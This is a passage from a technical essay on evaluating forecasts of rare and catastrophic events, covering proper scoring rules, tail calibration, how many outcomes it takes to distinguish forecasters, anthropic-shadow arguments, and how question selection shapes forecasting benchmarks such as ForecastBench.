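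Those two penalties show that the claim is partly right. If the forecaster had to choose one end of the range, the higher end would be much safer. The mean is also closer to that end in ratio terms, at about half the top figure and fifty times the bottom one. Someone who thinks in powers of ten, and so puts the middle of the range at 0.1%, may see the mean of 0.505% as an exaggeration.

Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede the point in a footnote. They write that a proper score encourages a forecaster with a wide range of beliefs to report the mean, but that the median may be closer to what people intuitively call the forecaster's true belief. For example, if a forecaster gives equal weight to 0.0001%, 0.01% and 1%, the median is 0.01% and the mean is about 0.34%.

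For most purposes the mean is a better number to use than the median. If there were 30,000 such events, with a third of them at each probability, about 101 would happen, nearly all of them in the 1% group. A forecaster who reported the median each time would predict three. Anyone who used the median to set a budget for prevention would spend far too little.

However, the mean depends almost entirely on the weight the forecaster gives the highest probability under consideration. If the weight on 1% drops from 50% to 5%, with the rest on 0.01%, the mean falls from 0.505% to about 0.06%. A forecaster may have little evidence for choosing between those weights, and no scoring rule can provide it.

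Incentives can also push the other way. MacKay points out that when only the top scorer wins a prize, forecasters have a reason to misreport, because someone in second place gains by gambling. On a rare event, the natural gamble is to go too low. A forecaster who believes 0.505% but reports 0.01% can expect a slightly better score more than 99 times in 100, and a much worse one only if the event happens. Neither incentive applied directly to the XPT's forecasts for 2100, since the organisers rewarded people for predicting one another's answers. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that this method also distorts forecasts. Now that the XPT's medians are public, participants in a future tournament could use them as a safe guess at what others will say.

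### Scores designed for rare events

MacKay describes a score for someone whose job is to forecast earthquakes. Most familiar scores treat "yes" and "no" alike, so a 1% forecast of an earthquake counts exactly like a 99% forecast of no earthquake, but MacKay's score treats them differently. A forecaster who gives an earthquake a probability of q is paid 1 − q, and is fined ln(1/q) if the earthquake happens. Suppose the right forecast is usually below one in a million. A forecaster who says so gets almost full pay. One who says 10% loses a tenth of every payment, but is fined only ln 10 (2.3) when an earthquake happens, compared with ln 1,000,000 (13.8) for a forecast of one in a million.

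This score visibly penalizes false alarms, but for small probabilities it is almost the same as the logarithmic score. The expected penalty for an error is p ln(p/q) + q − p, or 0.0094 and 0.036 for the table's two errors by a factor of 100. The two scores differ mainly near 100%. A forecaster who says 100% and sees no earthquake loses one payment, whereas the logarithmic penalty would be infinite. That difference is useful for paying earthquake forecasters, but it hardly helps to compare people who say 0.01% and 1%.

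Another approach is to score only the thresholds that matter for a particular decision. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, do this for tamoxifen, which doctors prescribe to prevent breast cancer in patients whose risk is above a threshold. Guidelines disagree about whether that threshold should be 1.66%, 2% or 3%. The researchers raised forecasts below 1.66% to 1.66% and lowered those above 3% to 3%, then computed the score. One of their models, tuned to a 2% threshold, had by far the worst ordinary Brier score, at 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others, but the best score after this adjustment.

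Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, splits squared error, of which the Brier score is a special case, into parts that add up to the total. In a simulation with 10,000 observations, two forecasting systems had nearly the same total error (4.14 and 4.02). The first system did much better on the part of the error that matters for decision thresholds below 10 (0.61 against 2.65) and much worse on the part for thresholds above 10 (3.53 against 1.36). Each part is itself a proper score, so forecasters can't improve it by misreporting. They could if an evaluator scored only the cases where something extreme had happened.

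The method works well on the table's second error when applied to the Brier score with a cut at 1%. On questions with a true probability of 0.01%, the low part averages 0.000002 for a forecaster who says 0.01% and 0.0001, fifty times as much, for one who says 1%. With the full Brier score, the second forecaster's average would be only about double the first's. In a mixed record, the low part treats every forecast of 1% or more as exactly 1%, so skill at forecasting elections no longer hides errors about rare events.

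Evaluators can give extra weight to extreme values when scoring forecasts of quantities such as rainfall or wind speed. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, trained models of British wind speeds with extra weight on winds above 12.5 metres per second, roughly the top 2.5%. In the simplest model, this cut miscalibration for strong winds by 45% but raised overall miscalibration by about 14%. Human forecasters who knew that rare events counted extra might similarly spend more time on those events and less on common ones.

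### Limits for forecasts of whole distributions

A forecast of tomorrow's rainfall can give a probability for every possible amount. Researchers who study extremes often want to know about the far end, or tail, of this distribution, such as the largest amount that could ever fall. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proves that proper scores can't reliably settle such questions.

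One of Brehmer and Strokorb's examples is the largest possible value. Suppose that floods in a valley can never exceed 5 metres, and that a forecaster knows the whole distribution of flood heights. If the forecaster mixes in a second distribution that reaches 50 metres, with a weight of one in a million, the largest possible flood in the forecast becomes ten times too high, but the expected score barely changes. With a weight of one in a billion, the score changes even less, and the maximum is still 50 metres. They show that this holds for every proper score, because a tiny admixture can only change an expected score by a tiny amount. The same problem affects forecasts of the rate at which a tail thins out. Less extreme quantities, such as the level that only 1% of floods exceed, are easier to score.

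The theorem doesn't carry over directly to yes-or-no questions. "Will a flood exceed 5 metres this year?" has a single probability, and any wrong estimate of it worsens the expected Brier or logarithmic score. With enough outcomes, the better forecaster will get the better score. But a weaker version of the problem remains. Under any proper score with finite penalties when the event doesn't happen, an overestimate raises the expected penalty by at most the difference between the penalties for the stated probability and for 0% when the event doesn't happen. That difference shrinks to zero along with the stated probability. A hundredfold overestimate therefore raises the expected penalty by less and less as the event becomes rarer, whichever such score an evaluator picks.

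Standard calibration checks can also miss errors in the probabilities of rare events. In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) examined 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 weather stations in central Europe. They corrected the raw forecasts with two statistical models, one of which assumed a thinner-tailed distribution. Both were well calibrated by the usual checks, and the thin-tailed model had an average score about 1% better. For heavy rain, however, its forecasts were badly miscalibrated while the other model's were mostly reliable, so a weather service that chose by average score would have picked the worse model for flood warnings.

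Allen and colleagues call a forecast tail calibrated if it is reliable about both how often extremes occur and how severe they are when they do. Only the first applies to yes-or-no questions. To test it for rainfall, they divide the number of days on which rainfall exceeded some high level by the sum of each day's forecast probability of exceeding it. A ratio near 1 is good, and a ratio below 1 means the forecasts were too high. For the thousand 1% forecasts, of which one came true, the ratio is 1/10.

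The ratio works on any set of yes-or-no forecasts, although overestimates and underestimates within the set can cancel out. It also requires that some of the forecast events have occurred. The highest threshold in the rainfall study was 15 millimetres. About one measurement in 200 exceeds it, so a dataset of that size would contain roughly 400 such cases.

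## How many outcomes it takes to tell two forecasters apart

Forecasters with better probabilities sometimes get worse scores through bad luck. Luck matters less as the number of questions grows, but how quickly this happens depends on how far apart the forecasts are and how often the events occur.

### Luck on ordinary questions

Suppose 100 events each have a true probability of 50%. One forecaster knows this and says 50% every time. Another is always off by ten percentage points, saying 40% for some events and 60% for others without knowing which way to lean. The first forecaster's Brier score is exactly 0.25 whatever happens. The second gets a penalty of 0.16 after leaning the right way and 0.36 after leaning the wrong way, or 0.26 on average. To beat the first forecaster, the second has to lean the right way more than 55 times in 100. MacKay puts the chance of doing so by luck at about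 16%. Over 400 events, the second forecaster has to lean the right way more than 220 times, and the chance falls to about 2%.

MacKay gets these figures by comparing how much the error and luck each affect the average penalty. The error adds 0.01. Luck typically moves the penalty on a single question by 0.1 in either direction, and its effect on the average shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. After 100 questions, that effect is 0.01, so the worse forecaster can make up for the error with a result one standard deviation better than expected, which happens about 16% of the time. After 400 questions, it takes two standard deviations, which happens about 2% of the time.

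MacKay built on simulations that Aldous (2019) ran in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, using 100 questions with true probabilities from 5% to 95%. A forecaster with a typical error of 15 percentage points won 76% of the time against one with an error of 20 points, and 92% of the time against one with an error of 25 points.

Tournaments with many contestants are less reliable. When Aldous simulated 300 contestants whose typical errors were spread evenly from zero to 30 points, the winner was most often around the hundredth most accurate, and the best never won. The best contestants all gave nearly the same forecasts and so got nearly the same score, while a few of the many less accurate contestants scored better because their errors happened to lean towards the actual outcomes. The effect weakens when even the best contestants make sizeable errors. Although the simulation left out that real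 contestants see much of the same evidence and tend to err in the same direction, winning one tournament is still poor evidence of skill.

Nobody knows the true probabilities of real events, so MacKay also gives a test that uses only the forecasts and the outcomes. If two people's forecasts typically differ by 0.1, luck changes the gap between their average scores by at most about 0.01 over 100 questions, so a gap of more than 0.02 is hard to explain by luck. MacKay won a departmental contest to forecast the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup, finishing 0.002 ahead of a colleague who had copied the bookmakers' odds, and concluded that the win was probably luck.

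*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) calculates how many questions an AI system needs to show that it forecasts better than prediction-market prices. The calculation assumes events close to even odds and system forecasts that typically differ from the market's by 15 percentage points. For an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage in Brier score, the system needs about 350 questions if the advantage is 0.02 and about 1,400 if it is 0.01.

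A few hundred questions are therefore enough to detect a moderate difference in skill on ordinary events, but these results don't carry over to rare events. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (Aldous and Bruss, 2020), which uses the same squared-error approach, explicitly excludes unlikely events with large consequences.

### Likelihood ratios for rare events

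For rare events, the likelihood ratio is easier to work with. It is how many times more probable the observed outcomes are under one forecaster's probabilities than under another's. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a series of independent events a 1% chance, and another gives each a 0.1% chance. Each time an event doesn't happen, the first had given that outcome a 99% chance and the second 99.9%, so the ratio for that event is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, in favour of the second forecaster.

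For independent events the ratios multiply, so n non-events in a row give a ratio of (0.999/0.99)ⁿ. This reaches 20 when

n = ln 20 / ln(0.999/0.99) ≈ 331.

Someone who initially thought the two forecasters equally likely to be right would then be about 95% sure that the lower figure was right. If the forecasters say 0.1% and 0.01% instead, it takes about 3,300 non-events to reach the same confidence. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is the difference between the two forecasters' total logarithmic scores, so this comparison is equivalent to the previous one.

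A single event is ten times as probable under the 1% forecast as under the 0.1% forecast, so it cuts a ratio of 20 to 1 in favour of the 0.1% forecast to 2 to 1. Returning to 20 to 1 then takes about 250 more non-events. Even if 0.1% is right, the chance of at least one event in 331 questions is 28%. If 1% is right, there is still a 3.6% chance of no events, which would wrongly favour the lower figure.

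The calculation also assumes that the events are independent. Suppose the forecasters estimate the chance that each of 331 banks will fail this month. Banks tend to fail together in a crisis, so a month without failures is closer to one observation than to 331. Coups in neighbouring countries and accidents at similar laboratories may also be correlated.

Non-events can show that a forecaster's probabilities are too high overall, but they show little about whether the higher probabilities went to the right events. Huang, Wang and Zhu (2025), in *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?*, studied tests of whether a measurement is related to a rare outcome. In one simulation, they kept the number of rare cases at 100 while increasing the total sample from 200 to 2,000. The tests' chance of detecting the relationship levelled off well below 100%, because once ordinary cases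 greatly outnumber rare ones, the information depends on the number of rare cases. If the measurement is a forecaster's stated probability, this result concerns resolution: three events, even alongside thousands of non-events, show very little about how well the forecaster distinguishes more likely rare events from less likely ones.

### The rule of three

Even when an event has never happened, we can estimate an upper limit on its probability. If that probability is r in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no events is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is roughly e^(−rn). This equals 5% when rn is about 3. So if no event occurs in n trials, 3/n is an upper limit on the rate with 95% confidence, because at any higher rate at least one event would occur more than 95% of the time. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

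Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that haven't appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 patients but warns that seeing no harm does not show that a drug is harmless. Reviewers should ask how carefully the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

The same rule gives an upper limit on the yearly chance of nuclear war. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, which makes 81 years without a nuclear war by the end of 2026. The limit is therefore 3/81, or about 3.7% a year. At that rate, the chance of a nuclear war by 2100 would be about 94%, so the limit excludes very little.

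The 81 years also barely help to choose between lower estimates. They favour a risk of 0.1% a year over 1% a year by only about 2 to 1, although the first implies a 7% chance of nuclear war by 2100 and the second a 52% chance. They favour 0.01% a year over 0.1% by only 1.08 to 1. These figures assume that the years were independent and equally dangerous, but only the United States had nuclear weapons until 1949, and 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, was probably far more dangerous than most. If the risk varied, the limit applies to the average over the period, and next year's risk could be higher.

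A much longer record exists for natural causes of extinction. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall exclude dangers that humans create so that they can use humanity's long record of survival as evidence. Applying the rule of three to the roughly 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed gives an upper limit of 0.0015% a year, or about 0.11% by 2100. The XPT's estimate of 0.004% for extinction from non-human causes is well below that limit. Advanced AI and engineered pandemics have no record of comparable length.

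### Rechecking the thought experiment

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G. F always reports the true probability, and G does the same but never goes below 1%. They estimate that F would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of scoring better than G with the logarithmic score, and a trillion with the Brier score.

They work in powers of the floor, ε = 0.01. G's average penalty exceeds F's by on the order of ε² under the logarithmic score and ε³ under the Brier score. They take the variance of the penalty on a single question to be about 0.1 under either score. The gap between F and G can be distinguished from luck only once the number of forecasts reaches the order of 1/ε⁴ or 1/ε⁶ respectively, which gives their two figures. Including the constants they left out raises the numbers to about two billion and two trillion.

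But this calculation assumes F and G answer different questions, so most of the luck in their scores comes from ordinary events. If F's questions happen to include more surprises, F scores worse, and it takes an enormous sample for such differences to average out. In a tournament, everyone answers the same questions. F and G then get identical penalties on every question with a true probability of 1% or more, so the luck on those questions cancels exactly.

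That leaves the questions with a true probability p below ε. The difference between G's Brier penalty and F's on such a question is

- ε² − p² if the event doesn't happen, which favours F slightly,
- ε² − p² − 2(ε − p) if it does, which favours G much more strongly.

On average F gains (ε − p)², and the variance of the gain is 4p(1 − p)(ε − p)², the same formula that MacKay uses to compare two forecasters. Averaging over all values of p from 0 to ε gives a gain of ε²/3 and a variance of about ε³/3 per question. For F to be ahead 95% of the time, the total expected gain over n such questions has to be 1.645 standard deviations:

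nε²/3 = 1.645 × √(nε³/3),

so n = 3 × 1.645² / ε ≈ 812.

Only one question in a hundred has a true probability this low, so the whole record must contain about 81,000 questions, less than a ten-millionth of the trillion. With the logarithmic score, the record must contain about 110,000, because that score's penalties vary more from one rare event to another.

G forecasts exactly 1% whenever the true probability is 1% or lower, so an evaluator could compare the two forecasters on those 800 or so questions alone and ignore the other 80,000.

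The average probability of these 812 events is 0.5%, so about four of them will happen. Each one reduces F's lead over G, on average, by as much as a hundred non-events increase it. If four events happen, F wins comfortably, but if eight happen, the two forecasters are about level. The choice between F and G therefore depends on about four events, and a little bad luck could reverse it. With so few events, the normal curve is also only a rough approximation. If we account for the different numbers of events that could occur, F's chance of winning is about 93% rather than 95%.

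Larger exaggerations take fewer questions to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor also imagine forecaster A, who puts extinction from AI at 1%, and forecaster B, who puts it at one in a million. If A and B gave these same probabilities for each of a series of independent events, 300 non-events in a row would favour B by 20 to 1. The number of questions needed would be almost the same if B had said one in a billion, because it depends on A's 1%, as in the rule of three. If A were right, there would be a 95% chance of at least one event in those 300 questions, and that event would favour A by 10,000 to 1.

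A few hundred suitable outcomes would expose a forecaster who routinely says 1% for one-in-a-million events, so Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call such exaggerations empirically undetectable. But the events would have to be independent, have known outcomes, and be similar enough to extinction for the comparison to be informative, and finding hundreds of them is a separate problem. Distinguishing smaller probabilities takes many more outcomes. The XPT's medians for extinction from AI by 2030 were one in a million and one in 5,000, and it would take about 15,000 comparable non-events to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1.

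### Extinction is a single event

If humanity survives to 2100, the XPT's superforecasters will have given that outcome 99% and the experts 94%, so survival favours the superforecasters' 1% estimate of extinction over the experts' 6% by

0.99 / 0.94 ≈ 1.05 to 1.

Someone who started out thinking the two estimates equally plausible would be 51.3% sure of the lower one after more than seventy years of survival. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in its favor would take about 58 independent worlds, all surviving. For extinction from AI alone, where the medians are 0.38% and 3%, survival to 2100 would favor the lower estimate by only 1.03 to 1.

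Extinction would favour the experts by 6 to 1, which is much stronger evidence, but nobody would be left to score it. Any score that people live to calculate therefore unfairly favours low estimates. If p is the true probability of extinction and q is the stated one, the Brier penalty is q² if humanity survives and (1 − q)² if it goes extinct, but nobody would record the second penalty. The average recorded penalty is then (1 − p)q², which is lowest at q = 0. A forecaster who only wanted a good score would say 0% whatever the evidence, so the Brier score is no longer proper when only one outcome leaves anyone to calculate it.

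This problem is smaller for the XPT's forecasts of catastrophe. If there is no catastrophe by 2100, that favours the superforecasters' 9% over the experts' 20% by 1.14 to 1. A catastrophe would favour the experts by 2.2 to 1, and in most cases people would be left to record it. Either outcome would still be weak evidence.

### Do survivors see a biased record?

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that records of past disasters lead people to underestimate the most destructive risks, because nobody can observe their own extinction. The "shadow" is the set of histories that nobody could look back on, such as one in which an asteroid 100 kilometres wide hit the Earth within the last million years.

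Suppose a supervolcanic eruption had a 50% chance of happening during some past period, and humans had a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 would have had an eruption, and people would have survived on 50 of them. There would also be people on the 500 planets that had no eruption. Of the 550 planets that still had people, only 50, or 9%, would have an eruption in their past. Survivors who took this 9% for the chance of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

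This factor grows without limit as the chance of surviving the event falls towards zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have no confidence in estimates based on history when the event would certainly wipe them out. They make an exception for evidence that doesn't depend on Earth's survival, such as telescope surveys of asteroids or observations of exploding stars in other galaxies.

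Thomas (2024) replies in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that this argument leaves out half of the evidence. People could only have seen a record they survived, which makes a record with few disasters less reassuring. But their survival is itself evidence that deadly disasters are rare. Thomas argues that the two effects cancel, so the historical frequency is a reasonable guide to the true rate.

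The example of the 1,000 planets shows how the effects cancel. A second possibility is that the chance of an eruption was only 10%, while the chance of surviving one was still 10%.

| Chance of an eruption | Planets with an eruption | Planets that still have people | Planets with people and no past eruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 550 | 500 |
| 10% | 100 | 910 | 900 |

Suppose people on one of these planets find no eruption in their past. If they take their own existence for granted, they compare 900 out of 910 with 500 out of 550, which favours the lower risk by only 1.09 to 1. But they are also more likely to exist if the risk is low, by 910 to 550, or 1.65 to 1. Multiplying the two ratios gives 1.8 to 1, the same as they would get by ignoring the shadow and comparing a 90% chance of no eruption with a 50% chance.

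Ćirković and colleagues give a formula for a series of possible disasters that leads to the same result. Let α be the chance of a disaster in each of N periods, and β the chance that a disaster kills everyone. The probability that k disasters happen and leave someone to look back on them is proportional to

αᵏ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵏ (1 − β)ᵏ.

For any given β below 1, the last factor does not depend on α, so the value of α that best fits the record is k/N, the observed frequency. If there have been no disasters, the expression reduces to (1 − α)ᴺ, which does not depend on β. A record without disasters is therefore equally strong evidence of a low rate whether the events would be harmless or would certainly kill everyone. This contradicts the claim that such a record deserves no confidence.

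The remaining disagreement is about whether people may count their own existence as evidence. Thomas quotes an argument by Tegmark and Bostrom. If intelligent life needs 4.6 billion years to evolve, any intelligent observers will find that their planet has lasted at least that long, even if disasters sterilise a typical region of space every thousand years. On this view, Earth's survival is not evidence of how common such disasters are. Thomas answers that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, and that it doesn't matter in itself whether they could easily have had different evidence.

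Thomas's answer is convincing when someone exists before the danger and then lives through it. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) describes Alice, who survives a global catastrophe. Her survival is some evidence that a large share of humanity survived, even though she could never have observed her own death. The answer is more open to dispute for disasters in the distant past, before there were any observers. If the universe is large enough, someone will look back on billions of lucky years however often disasters occur. Philosophers disagree about how much people should infer from being among those observers.

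Much of the 200,000-year record of *Homo sapiens* is closer to Alice's case, since people were alive throughout. If Thomas is right, the limit of about 0.11% on the probability of natural extinction by 2100 needs no correction for survivorship. Forecasts for 2100 are closer still, because the forecasters wrote down their probabilities before facing the danger, and survivors could compare them without special adjustment. Survival would still favour a forecast of 1% over one of 6% by only 1.05 to 1.

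## How the choice of questions shapes a track record

Telling two forecasters apart takes hundreds of outcomes, so people who compile track records need many questions. They choose ones that will settle soon, have a clear answer, and are uncertain enough for people to want to forecast them. Questions about most rare catastrophes fail at least one of these tests. A pandemic that kills 10% of humanity would be easy to recognise, but few people would enter a contest on whether one will happen by March, and nobody would get a score for decades on a question about 2100. By mid-2025, even the organisers of the XPT, a tournament about extinction, could score participants on only 38 near-term questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

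### How questions get into a record

Recent test sets for AI forecasters consist mostly of short-term questions. *WorldReasoner* (2026) collected questions as they settled, so most of its 345 questions settled between December 2025 and February 2026. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) describes a trial set of 300 questions, most of them about three months from their deadlines and none more than two years. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) used questions with high trading volume from the prediction market Polymarket, partly because volume suggests public interest.

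Writing questions from news reports introduces another bias, because journalists report what happened and rarely mention things that predictably didn't happen. Paleka and colleagues quote a question from one such dataset about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, and by their subjective estimate the same is true of over 90% of the dataset.

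The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a table in which 3,220 of the benchmark's 6,402 questions came from a single database of armed conflicts. Those questions followed a few fixed templates about whether violence would increase in a given region. The table also lists 688 questions about sports and 259 about science and technology.

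ForecastBench uses questions in different proportions, though. As of August 2026, each round had 250 "dataset" questions, which a program generates from sources like the conflict database, and 250 "market" questions from forecasting platforms (Dominus, *The Copier Line*, 2026). Both halves count equally towards the overall score. The mix may change again, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced updated dataset questions for autumn 2026.

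About half of the market questions are priced within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so the benchmark does include improbable events. But Dominus describes these as questions the market has nearly settled. Someone who gives a 2% chance to a candidate far behind on the eve of an election is reading the polls, which is little practice for estimating the risk of a pandemic.

### Scores depend on the questions

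*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that in two samples from ForecastBench, 14% and 11% of the market events happened, compared with 44% and 41% of the dataset events. Someone who knew only these base rates and always gave them as forecasts would have a Brier score, where lower is better, of about 0.11 on the market questions and 0.24 on the dataset questions. The market score is less than half the other because the market events happened less often, not because forecasting them took more skill. The paper's best AI system scored 90.7 on questions from the forecasting site Manifold and 49.6 on questions from Yahoo! Finance, on a scale where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% earns 50.

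A forecaster's published score can change even when their forecasts don't. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered ForecastBench's questions once, in July 2024. To compare them with AI systems that answered other questions later, the benchmark measures how much better or worse each forecaster did than the market price on the same questions. It then converts that margin into an index, using the average difficulty of all the market questions so far. Dominus found that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August because the pool of questions had become harder, although their margin over the market stayed the same. The leading AI system scored 76.6 in August, below the superforecasters' April score but above their August score.

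### Finley's tornadoes

In 1884, John Park Finley of the US Army's weather service tested a method for forecasting tornadoes. He made 2,803 forecasts, each for a particular district and period.

| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time. But someone who always forecast "no tornado" would never have warned anyone and would still have been right 98.2% of the time.

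Finley's forecasts did contain information. A tornado followed 28% of his warnings and only 0.9% of his other forecasts. If he had stated those percentages instead of "yes" and "no", his Brier score would have been 0.0153, better than the 0.0179 from stating the base rate of 1.8% every time. The count of his correct answers did not reflect this because his 72 false alarms outnumbered his 28 hits. Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, makes the general point that as events become rarer, accuracy depends almost entirely on the cases where nothing happened.

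Proper scores avoid Finley's problem, but an average over mixed questions can still hide skill at forecasting rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions about events with a 50% chance and 50 about events with a 5% chance. One forecaster foresees every outcome in the rare half and says 50% to everything else, which gives an average Brier score of

(0 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.125.

Another forecaster knows only the base rate for the rare half of the questions and scores 0.0475 on them, but manages 0.15 on the even-odds questions. This second forecaster averages about 0.099, which is the better overall score.

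A score of 0.15 on even-odds questions takes real skill, because the forecaster has to sort them into one group where about 18% of the events happen and another where about 82% do. A forecaster with much less skill, whose groups came out at 28% and 72%, would already do slightly better overall than the one with perfect foresight about rare events. If the rare events had a 0.1% chance instead of 5%, groups of 46% and 54% would be enough. A forecaster who wants to win on a mixed record therefore does better to spend time on the even-odds questions.

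### Opposite errors that cancel

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of 1,000 political events and 1,000 economic ones. If 50 of the political events and 150 of the economic ones happen, that is 200 out of 2,000, and the forecaster looks perfectly calibrated at 10%. But the political forecasts were twice as high as they should have been, and the economic ones were a third too low. Sorting the forecasts into narrower probability bins wouldn't reveal this, because every forecast was exactly 10%. If the record had contained 3,000 political questions instead of 1,000, and 5% of those events had still happened, the overall rate would have been 7.5%, and the forecasts would have looked too high.

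Errors in real prediction markets vary by field. Le (2026) examined 292 million trades in 327,000 yes-or-no contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket. Prices in political markets were persistently too close to 50%, so favourites won more often than their prices implied and long shots won less often. On Kalshi, the size of the errors also depended on how far off the event was, and this effect differed between fields.

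*The knowability of the future* examines a still larger collection, about a million settled contracts from four platforms, and finds that prices closely matched observed frequencies overall, "despite systematic biases". According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), the biases included overestimates and underestimates in some highly consequential areas. The close overall match therefore does not guarantee that prices are accurate in any one of those areas.

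### Many questions with one cause

Paleka and colleagues point out that many questions about American policy in 2025, such as whether the government would resume collecting student loan payments, depended on who won the 2024 presidential election. Suppose the election is a toss-up, and 200 policies each have an 80% chance of happening if one candidate wins and a 20% chance if the other does. An honest forecaster gives every policy a 50% chance and scores 0.25. A gambler assumes the first candidate will win and gives every policy an 80% chance. The gambler scores about 0.16 if that candidate wins and about 0.52 otherwise, for an average of 0.34.

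The gambler is the worse forecaster but will finish ahead half the time. This would be true even with 2,000 questions, because they all depend on the same election. Some contestants do choose winning over accuracy. The winner of a 2022 contest, whom Paleka and colleagues quote, admitted to arranging answers to maximise their chance of coming first.

A standard formula shows how much evidence correlation removes. If the scores on any two questions have a correlation of ρ, luck affects the average over n questions as much as it would affect the average over

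n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, a hundred questions are worth about nine independent ones, and no number of questions is worth more than ten.

*Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, compares those forecasts with Polymarket's prices on 16 races the day before the election. The superforecasters had the better Brier score, 0.086 against 0.101, assuming that the Democrat won the still undecided race in Alaska. About three quarters of that gap comes from Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, where the superforecasters gave the Democrats better chances than Polymarket did and the Democrats won. If the polls had overestimated Democrats nationally, all three forecasts could have counted against the superforecasters at once. The comparison is fair, since both sides forecast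 the same races, but because one polling error can affect several races, it is much closer to one test than to sixteen.

Some question sets also contain near-duplicates. ForecastBench can include the same question in later rounds, and the same dataset question with several different deadlines. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) avoids this by keeping one round and one deadline for each underlying question. *Yesterday's Tomorrows* limits its first set to one main question per family of events and two per theatre of conflict. A pandemic is harder to correct for, because it can affect questions about elections, oil prices and football at once.

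### Judging forecasters only after disasters

Public interest in forecasts peaks after a disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) lists headlines such as "He told us so" about people who had predicted the 2008 financial crisis. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for not warning the public. Courts later acquitted the scientists.

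If people only check forecasts after disasters, forecasters do best by always predicting one. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. Suppose a financial crash happens once in 20 years, and each year an alarmist gives it a 90% chance and a careful forecaster gives it 5%. If people check only the forecasts for the crash year, the alarmist scores better.

| Forecast every year | Brier score in the crash year | Average over all 20 years |
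|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.77 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.05 |

Someone who looks only at the crash year will take the alarmist for a genius.

Keeping only the years with a crash also makes a proper score improper. If the forecaster states q, the only penalty anyone records is (1 − q)². That is lowest at q = 100%, whatever the forecaster believes. (Forecasts of extinction have the opposite problem, since only survivors could score them.)

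A milder form of selection still distorts the score. Let p be the true probability, and suppose that people check every crash year but only a fraction w of the quiet years. The expected recorded penalty is then proportional to

p(1 − q)² + w(1 − p)q²,

which is lowest at

q = p / (p + w(1 − p)).

If crashes have a 1% chance and people check one quiet year in a hundred, the best forecast to give is about 50%.

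Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a simulation with 10,000 outcomes. One forecaster used all the available information, and an "extremist" added 2.5 to each of that forecaster's predictions. The extremist's mean squared error was about ten times as large over all the outcomes (6.96 against 0.67), but smaller on the largest 5% of them (1.61 against 2.12). The effect disappeared when the outcomes were highly predictable, because the better forecaster then predicted most of the extremes, though financial crises are much less predictable than that.

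Someone who predicted a crisis does deserve some praise, though. A crash is 18 times as probable under the alarmist's 90% forecast as under the careful forecaster's 5%, which is substantial evidence for the alarmist. But each quiet year favours the careful forecaster by 0.95 to 0.10, or 9.5 to 1, so two quiet years more than cancel the evidence from one crash. A newspaper profile of someone who predicted a crisis should therefore also include how often they had predicted one before.

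Lists of forecasters' failures raise the same problem. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) argues that top forecasters underestimate AI progress every year, and mentions that in the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, which it did. But events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, and a list of surprises leaves out the AI events that were given 5% and did not happen. A pattern of underestimates across all of the forecasters' AI questions would be much stronger evidence.

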